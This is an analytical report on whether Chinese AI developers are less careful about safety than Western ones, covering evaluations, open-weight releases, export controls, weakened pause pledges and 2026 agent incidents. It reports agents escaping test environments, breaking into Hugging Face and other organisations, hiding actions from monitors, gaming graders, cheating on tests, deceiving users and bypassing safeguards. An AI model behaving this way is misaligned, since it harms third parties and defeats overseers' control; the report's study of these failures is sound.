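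CAICT's report also says that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to induce it. The report doesn't name the model or give the original rate, so readers can't tell whether harmful answers rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

CAICT tested no American models in this round, so its results can't support the claim that Chinese developers handle safety risks less responsibly than American ones. CAICT says foreign evaluators tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws and values. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT has since expanded its benchmark to cover frontier risks, and the February 2026 version also includes tests for particular settings, such as energy.

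Such results go out of date quickly. In late 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a more realistic set of cyberattacks. None got past real defences such as a web firewall, and the researchers concluded that models were not yet a significant threat in practice. Within about eight months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

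### Models that recognise a test

All of these results are reliable only if models behave in tests as they would in ordinary use. But some models change their behaviour when they notice they are being tested, as TC260 warned in its framework and Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

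LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* compares how often Chinese and American models think about how their work will be scored. LatchBio gave the models the same software tools and the highest available level of reasoning, then searched the records for signs of such thinking. Kimi K3 showed these signs in about 61% of 2,544 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. Kimi K3 spent a lot of effort guessing what the test's writer wanted, and sometimes referred to a grader that didn't exist.

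The more likely explanation for Kimi K3's higher rate is that Moonshot trained it heavily on tasks with automatic scoring, not that it is twice as deceptive. A model can work out what its grader rewards without hiding anything, and LatchBio could count only the reasoning that a model wrote down. Kimi K3's results still call for caution, because a model whose reasoning so often refers to its grader may behave differently when nobody is grading it.

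A model that recognises a safety test might refuse more often to look safe. It might also attack a corporate network because it recognises that the network is simulated and nobody would get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Kimi K3's willingness to attack AISI's network is compatible with this, although weak safeguards are the simpler explanation.

Models have also cheated on tests, and at least one comparison found more cases among American models than Chinese ones. CAISI reviewed records of models attempting 40 cybersecurity problems. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a problem with an answer from the internet and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 models, Alibaba's QwQ or Anthropic's models. Four cases are too few to rank the models, especially since CAISI did not run each one the same number of times. Chinese agents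 have also shown in tests that they can deceive users, evade restrictions and conceal their failures, according to a September 2026 Reuters report cited by the Indian Express.

The most direct way to compare how Chinese and American AI agents misbehave is to test them in the same invented situations. Anthropic (2026) did this with its own models and models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic competes with all the others, so an independent group should repeat the work before anyone uses it to rank them. The researchers were also looking for bad behaviour, so their results can show what an agent might do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

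## How releasing open weights changes the safety question

Because the weights of most leading Chinese models are public, anyone can test the models without asking the developer, or misuse them without the developer finding out. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Releasing weights openly is the most visible difference between Chinese and American practice, but it does not by itself prove that Chinese developers are careless.

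### What a developer gives up

When a company keeps its weights private, customers send requests to its servers and get answers. The company decides who can have an account. It can also screen requests and answers, keep records and ban people who seem to be planning an attack.

Publishing the weights removes most of the developer's control over how a model is used. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that people can run the model outside the developer's app or API (a connection that lets other software use a model). The developer never sees what they ask. A downloaded copy also lacks the filters on the developer's servers. Another company that hosts the model can add its own filters, but a criminal running a private copy has no reason to.

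A developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that taking down a release would have no practical effect because copies would remain online. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people already have. If one of those copies starts acting against its user's intentions, the developer can't switch it off.

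A developer releasing open weights has to judge the model's dangers at the time of release, including those that may only appear later. For example, someone might build better tools for the model that make it much more capable than it was in the original tests.

A model's size gives some protection. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Kimi K3, with more than two trillion parameters, is too large for a lone criminal to run on a laptop, but they could still rent servers.

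### Which safeguards remain

Every copy of a model's weights includes its training to refuse harmful requests. But Hedlin warns that users can often remove such safeguards easily, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, finds that people can modify a released model to bypass them. CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) cites research in which people with little computing power and varying expertise could make open models better at harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

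A high refusal rate at launch is weak evidence about what a modified copy will do. Somebody will probably remove the model's safeguards, so a careful developer would also test a version without them before releasing the weights.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longer, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skill. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data, but the resulting model, presumably Kimi K3.1 Pro, still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. One possible reason is that finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A single benchmark can't show how much attacking ability remained, but the result is a reason not to assume that filtering the data makes a model harmless.

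Developers can also use licences to restrict how people use open weights. In August 2026, MiniMax published the weights of a video model, MiniMax-H3, with a licence that bars its use in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West* reports that the company cited uncertain regulation of deepfakes, content safety and copyright, and that Hollywood studios were suing it. The licence may protect MiniMax from lawsuits, but a licence won't stop someone who already intends to break the law.

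### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Most American AI companies charge people to use their models, which helps pay for training. A company that gives its weights away lets others offer the same model without paying the company. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) proposes five possible reasons for giving models away and notes that several may apply at once.

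One benefit of releasing open weights is adoption abroad. Stanford HAI found that DeepSeek's early models appealed to users because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where they weren't the best available. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. By March 2026, people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Prominent adopters include the Japanese company Rakuten, which built its government-backed Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3, and the developers of Singapore's flagship model, who started from Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

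Because Chinese companies are behind, they also lose less by giving their models away than the leader would. Customers who want the best model will probably pay an American company anyway. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue this way but gained trust and recognition and became real competitors to American laboratories.

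A shortage of computing power also pushes companies to release open weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity, Scientific American reports. The company still planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says openness also benefits the state by widening the market for Chinese AI chips and spreading Chinese technical standards in developing countries.

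The Chinese government encourages developers to release open weights. Its AI+ plan supports open models, according to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* (2025). At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi praised "open source and openness" (开源开放). But AI Under Heaven traces the slogan to a 2017 policy and reads it as a broad call to share research and technology, which doesn't guarantee that frontier models will stay open.

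Most of these reasons apply to a company that is behind and short of chips. If it took the lead and could serve all its customers, it would have much more to gain from keeping its weights private. Today's open releases are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese developers would do at the frontier. Alibaba already kept Qwen3.7 closed before publishing the weights for Qwen3.8.

### How Chinese officials weigh the risk

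Beijing could have blocked the most capable releases of 2026 but didn't. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that officials examined the risk closely, and Chinese law doesn't require the tests that would reveal it.

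Officials have become more concerned, though. Sheehan and Singer saw growing worry in TC260's 2025 framework about the abuse of open-source models. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The most extreme option was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Two of Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

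Xi gave his speech in favour of openness nine days after that report. At about that time, China's economic planners linked the sharing of open-source technology with systems for ensuring compliance, while standards officials started work on rules about how developers release open models and how others reuse them. The Jamestown Foundation expects "tiered governance" (分级管理), which would presumably mean stricter rules for riskier models. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulation might change soon as models such as GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier.

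Chinese experts publicly discuss whether releasing open weights is safe. Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai that July covered open weights, with Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan among the speakers. In September, its newsletter AI Safety in China published an analysis headlined "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" That month, a senior CAC official also warned about models that break out of test environments, but in November the World Internet Conference, which the CAC co-hosts, made open source its main theme.

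Tiered rules would require officials to measure how dangerous a model is. CNAS warns that they have no reliable way to do this, and that a dangerous model cleared under a badly set threshold will spread around the world. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's calculation. If she is right, China will probably restrict open release only after a model has done serious damage and copies of it have spread widely.

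### What the October 2026 export controls restrict

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of the controls as still unsettled. Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies beforehand.

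Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights or core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test by 20 October, because the largest had used about a fifth of that computing power. Four models had passed the second test, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Many more could meet the third, because ranking organisations often disagree and a model might qualify on one narrow measure.

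| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Let foreigners use a covered model through an app, website or API | No licence |
| Share technology that is already public | No licence |
| Publish a covered model's weights | Automatic licence |
| Run a covered model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Install a covered model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
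| Export AI that generates and disguises malicious code, above set thresholds | Prohibited |

The ministry says companies can export under an automatic licence more or less as soon as they report the export, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article also relays a state-media account's claim that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. AI Safety in China headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight".

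The commerce ministry says the controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports. But the three tests for large models measure size and success, which only roughly indicate danger. A small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens could fall outside all three. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the controls are mainly a source of leverage. Foreigners could keep using a model through a Chinese provider, which would leave them dependent on it, while the state could later slow or stop transfers of the weights.

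The ban on exporting certain cyber capabilities looks more like a safety rule. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that it covers AI with high success rates at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. If regulators applied the ban to general-purpose models, it could stop an open release that would otherwise get an automatic licence. It is unclear whether they would. The ban also mentions attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems, but not biological weapons.

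The draft also gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, ChinaTalk notes, because it exempts technology that is already public. A company that rushed would have less time for safety tests.

### Is open release irresponsible?

Western companies also publish weights. The Wire China lists OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 alongside DeepSeek V4, and Meta has released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a personal device. If publishing weights is irresponsible in itself, these companies are irresponsible too.

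American companies usually keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies often release the weights of theirs. The risk of a release depends more on whether it gives people a harmful ability they couldn't already get than on whether the model is its developer's best. A release adds little risk if an equally capable open model already exists, so the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold adds the most.

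The charge of carelessness is strongest when a company publishes a model that is clearly more capable than earlier open ones without showing that it has tested for severe dangers. Kimi K3 is a troubling example, since it was better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. These inadequate precautions are more serious because nobody can take the weights back. A developer that tested thoroughly and then published a fairly weak model would not deserve the same criticism.

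Openness also has safety benefits, because outsiders can test the models. According to The Wire China, this testing is especially valuable between rivals like the United States and China, because neither has to trust the other's developers or government. It would help verify compliance with an agreement on released models, though not one on models that companies use only in-house.

Defenders can use open models as well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform used GLM-5.2 to patch its security, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. A company that runs a model on its own servers also doesn't have to send details of its weaknesses to anyone else. In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. This is a good answer to fears about data going to China, but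 it doesn't address misuse by the server's owner.

Open weights also spread power. Countries without a leading laboratory can build on a model that no foreign company can switch off, though they still depend on its developer for the next version. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", Scientific American reports.

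Open release becomes harder to justify as models improve. Suppose a million people use a model and ten of them want to cause mass harm. If the model can only help them write convincing spam, society can cope, and the benefits to everyone else may easily justify the release. If it can guide an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen, one success could outweigh all the benefits. The developer of a closed service might catch some of the ten, but the developer of an open model would have no way to look for them.

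The point at which open release becomes too risky probably depends on the type of threat. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days or weeks, so delaying a release can help them a lot. Developing a vaccine takes much longer, so a short delay would do little against a new pathogen. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiered release, in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce the risks enough. This works only if every capable developer complies, because one open release is enough to spread a dangerous capability.

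### Has any Chinese developer held a model back?

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of cyber risk, the clearest public case of a Chinese developer holding back a release for safety, but it published them later. Moonshot changed what its model learned and still published it. Alibaba withheld its top model in spring 2026, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica. MiniMax's regional licence was a response to legal risk.

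No Chinese company is known to have permanently withheld a model's weights because they were too dangerous. That may be because none has yet built a model it considered dangerous enough. But open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so Chinese developers may soon have to decide whether to release the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

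## Whether Western developers are more careful

American companies publish far more about the dangers of their models than Chinese companies do, and in 2026 they held back more models and training runs. But their AI agents caused the most serious known accidents of the year by breaking into other organisations' systems. The assumption compares Chinese developers with Western ones, so the same four tests apply to both: recognising severe risks, testing for them, adding safeguards that work, and holding a model back when the safeguards fall short.

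### Recognition, testing and safeguards

The leading American companies openly recognise severe risks. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Other Western companies do worse. The institute found no evidence that Elon Musk's xAI was engaging with the most extreme risks, and it says the leaders of the French developer Mistral consistently play them down.

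The American advantage is clearest in testing. The leading companies usually publish a system card with a major release, a long document about what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also requires a broader Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all public models and any in-house model that poses significantly more risk, including any that does large-scale research on its own. China's rules on generative AI don't cover in-house models. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of a Risk Report to publish their findings, and they may criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

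Outside reviewers have found weak safeguards in American companies too. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

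OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders review the systems it uses to monitor its own agents. The outside assessments that Tencent and DeepSeek commissioned seem to have covered their models but not such systems. But the OpenAI review is also evidence that a company can test a great deal and still have safeguards that fail.

### Models and training runs held back

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is probably the best example of a company holding back a model before anything had visibly gone wrong. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to it and waited until June to release a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended, citing national security.

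Most of the other restraint in 2026 followed accidents. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

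In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and resumed training on 1 October.

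OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence of care than the pauses, because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. However, a company can still use a shelved model in-house, where agents can also cause accidents.

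These decisions required some sacrifice, but not much. An 11-day pause is about a twentieth of a seven-month lead over China. Companies whose agents had just broken into other people's systems also had strong legal and commercial reasons to pause, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's November decision to delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks was a larger sacrifice.

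No Chinese company is known to have paused training in this way, but Chinese developers have also had fewer reasons to do so. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as good at narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had put on general sale. A fairer comparison will be possible once a Chinese company has a model as capable as Mythos.

### How promises to stop became conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did.

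Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

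The new policy contains two promises to delay, both about what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. Its working definition is roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Each promise has a condition:

| When the promise applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
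| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise applies in a close race against a competitor that is careless or whose safety work is hard to judge. Many people who argue for racing think the contest with China is, or soon will be, such a race. The assumption that Chinese developers are careless can therefore release an American company from its promise to stop. Chinese companies make this more likely by publishing so little, since Anthropic can't have strong evidence about precautions that no outsider has seen. But a careless American competitor would release Anthropic from the promise just as easily. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the policy still had an appendix on competitors.

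The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Its reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies' calls for a pause would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

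Anthropic's argument has some merit. A promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and it's better for the public to know when the company would actually stop. Anthropic also delayed a training run in November, when the policy may not have required it to. But a pledge to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons to continue, and competition is the main reason. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had tested it.

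The change narrows the gap between American and Chinese developers but does not close it. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published frameworks, so the only public promises of this kind they could have weakened were those Z.ai made in Seoul.

### The American accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation that was supposed to isolate them from one another. METR found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

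The delay is at least as worrying as the attack. A developer can switch off a misbehaving agent only after noticing the problem, and OpenAI took a week to connect a large attack with its own test.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The Indian Express reported a separate incident in which an Anthropic agent submitted a fake tip about a homicide (*China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*).

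There were probably many smaller incidents besides the one involving Hugging Face. OpenAI has been reviewing what its agents did and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Some of those cases may have been trivial, but the number makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as isolated bad luck.

Using evidence from before the attack, the Future of Life Institute had already identified part of the problem. It advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model in-house before employees used it widely, rather than afterwards. It also wanted to end OpenAI leaders' power to override the company's safety advisers.

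These accidents are strong evidence that American companies can't reliably prevent loss of control. They are weaker evidence that Chinese companies would do better, since a less capable agent may stay inside its test environment only because it can't find a way out.

### Chinese cases

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents on Chinese AI agents and interviewed a dozen people. It found no evidence that any agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. But there are several milder cases.

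In October 2026, Tencent acknowledged that its agents had acted outside their limits, apparently the first major Chinese company to do so. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced a large group of agents to Tencent's cloud platform. Between 28 September and 8 October, the agents made at least 2,818 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. They sought everyday facts, such as which entrance people use at a zoo, and tried other methods when Amap blocked them. Most attempts failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had worked together.

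Two days after the report appeared, Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and had not intended the behaviour. It promised tighter network controls and better monitoring. The Indian Express describes the incident as less egregious than the American ones, and nobody is known to have lost private data. But the basic failure was the same, since agents in an evaluation did things on the internet that their operator hadn't intended.

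Chinese developers have reported other cases themselves. According to the AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards. Researchers building ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, found that it had connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity.

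A test by the Canadian company Cohere is harder to interpret. When Cohere asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write a rule for detecting harmful downloads, the model tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Similar behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to The Standard's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*.

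A leftover habit from training is a simpler explanation than spying. If Alibaba's training environments routinely saved files to its own servers, a model could learn to do the same elsewhere. Cohere competes with Qwen, and critics said its tests had steered the model towards the behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere denied steering the first attempt and published its raw records. Either way, the case is better evidence of untidy training than of a Chinese agent escaping control.

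### Why the known Chinese record is milder

The Chinese record could look milder because there have been fewer incidents, because Chinese agents are less capable, or because Chinese companies report fewer of their incidents. Counting known cases can't show which explanation is right. Suppose the public knows of five American incidents and one Chinese incident. If American companies disclose half of theirs and Chinese companies disclose a tenth, each country has had ten.

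There is decent evidence that capability explains part of the difference. In one experiment where agents competed for a simulated customer contract, those running on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, and became more deceptive after learning from earlier rounds. American models did no better, according to Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese cases showed the same warning signs American laboratories were seeing, but "in less capable systems". If he is right, Chinese companies could have accidents like OpenAI's once their agents improve, unless they first learn from the American accidents.

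Differences in how incidents are reported probably explain part of it too. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported". Chinese companies face less outside scrutiny and fewer whistleblowers, and the law requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents only to the authorities. The Amap case became public because outsiders found it. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, the link to Tencent rested at first on network addresses, a server name and anonymous sources, so the researchers might easily have failed to identify the operator.

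American disclosure is also far from complete. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI did. In May and June, OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages on it, sharing answers to test tasks and ways around their restrictions. The case attracted wide attention only in September, when China's Ministry of State Security was among those who publicised it, as Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports. The public also doesn't know what happened at most of the at least 100 organisations that OpenAI contacted.

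If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a foreign company, the victim could complain even if the developer said nothing. The lack of any such complaint is therefore some evidence that no Chinese agent has caused a large breach abroad. It is much weaker evidence about accidents inside China, where a victim might prefer to stay quiet. Alibaba declined to comment even on the Amap case.

### What leading companies did with their leads

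The safety version of the race argument holds only if Western developers would use a lead to take more time on safety. For several years, American developers could have slowed down a little without losing first place.

Western developers have used some of their lead for safety. Anthropic used part of its lead in cyber capability to restrict Mythos while it prepared a version with safeguards. OpenAI's two announced training pauses add up to about 25 days, or 12% of a seven-month lead, though the first covered only some of its training. That figure understates the effort, because most safety work happens while development continues. But 25 days is much less than people might expect from an industry whose leaders say they want more time.

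One reason is that no single company holds the American lead over China. If Anthropic stopped for six months, it might still be level with the best Chinese developers, but OpenAI and Google would probably be well ahead of it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the runner-up, which in practice is usually another American company. Anthropic's policy is similar, since the company promises to delay only while it leads every competitor, including American ones.

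A longer lead over China might therefore improve safety little. Tighter export controls could set Chinese companies back another six months without changing the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. American companies would spend the extra time on safety only if they agreed to slow down together or the government made them. Amodei has called for both, but current state laws let each developer set its own thresholds.

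A company can also extend its lead by keeping a powerful model in-house and using it to speed up its own research. Restricting outsiders' access to Mythos did nothing to prevent this.

### Differences between companies

Nationality explains only part of how careful a developer is. In the AI Safety Index, where an A is worth 4 points, the five American companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. Two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, are about 2 points apart, nearly twice the gap between the national averages. Mistral came last despite the EU's stricter laws.

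A developer's country still matters, since no Chinese company came close to the top three American ones. Some of the reasons are national, such as a press that investigates companies and employees who can criticise them in public, but others depend on the company. No federal law made Anthropic restrict Mythos, and American journalists and whistleblowers haven't made xAI careful.

High grades don't prevent accidents either. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best scores in the index, but they are also the two companies whose agents are known to have broken into outside organisations. They build some of the most capable agents, test them heavily and disclose more than most companies, all of which would lead to more known accidents. Their precautions may be better than anyone else's but still too weak for the models they are building.

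The safety version of the race argument compares China with "the West", but the winner would be a particular company, and it might be xAI rather than Anthropic. A policy that speeds up American AI in general, such as blocking state safety laws, helps both, and it may give the most help to the companies that those laws would have forced to be more careful.

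## How distrust affects each side's conduct, and what government talks have produced

If the United States speeds up its AI development because it assumes China is careless about safety, China could become more careless. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that two Chinese scholars made much the same argument that May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks talk of an "AI race" weakens the incentives for safety and increases mistrust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sees a paradox in which both countries may become less secure as each tries to protect itself with a technological lead.

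Their worry amounts to a loop with four steps:

1. Western speakers say that China will be careless with AI, so the West has to stay ahead.
2. Chinese officials take this as an excuse for holding their country back, and become suspicious of safety proposals in general.
3. Both governments come to see restraint as a gift to the other side.
4. Developers in both countries take less care, which seems to confirm what each side believed about the other.

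If Western racing leads Chinese developers to take less care, the assumption that they are careless is partly self-fulfilling. Racing would then increase the risk from Chinese developers, and that could cancel its benefit.

### The evidence for each step

Amodei's September 2026 argument and similar statements by American officials document the first step. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

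There is also decent evidence for the second step. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) takes the rebuke as a sign that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. Guo objected to confrontation but did not deny in that statement that AI is dangerous.

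Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and thinks democracies must stay ahead, so Chinese officials who see containment in his essay have understood him. They would be wrong to conclude that he made up the dangers to justify it.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met the same suspicion in government talks. He told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Sullivan could be wrong about their motives, but the Biden administration was restricting chip sales to China while it proposed talks on safety, which gave Chinese officials a reason to connect the two.

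Chinese experts who favour cooperation share some of this suspicion. Cai wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept assessment rules that the United States had written alone. She also warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

State media have been less hostile than the fearmongering charge might suggest. Just before the May 2026 summit, People's Daily called AI safety a challenge both countries shared. In November, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted Cui Fan, a trade scholar, who thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Cui had grounds for this view, since Bessent had said almost the same thing.

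The evidence for the third step is mostly American. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, which is short for "super intelligence". He told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

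Statements by Chinese leaders that restraint would be a loss are harder to find. Xi was complaining about exclusion when he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country." The think tank CAICT ranked loss of control fairly low, but it didn't argue that caution would help America.

The fourth step is conjecture, at least for China. There is no known case of a Chinese company or regulator doing less testing because of something a Western speaker said. The simulated race described earlier is only weak evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking. In the United States, a written policy does fit this step, because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors do. But those competitors include American companies, so distrust of China can't be the whole reason.

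### What Chinese readers learn of Western warnings

The loop assumes that Western accusations reach people in China along with the warnings about AI. Often they don't. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) presents a study of 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays:
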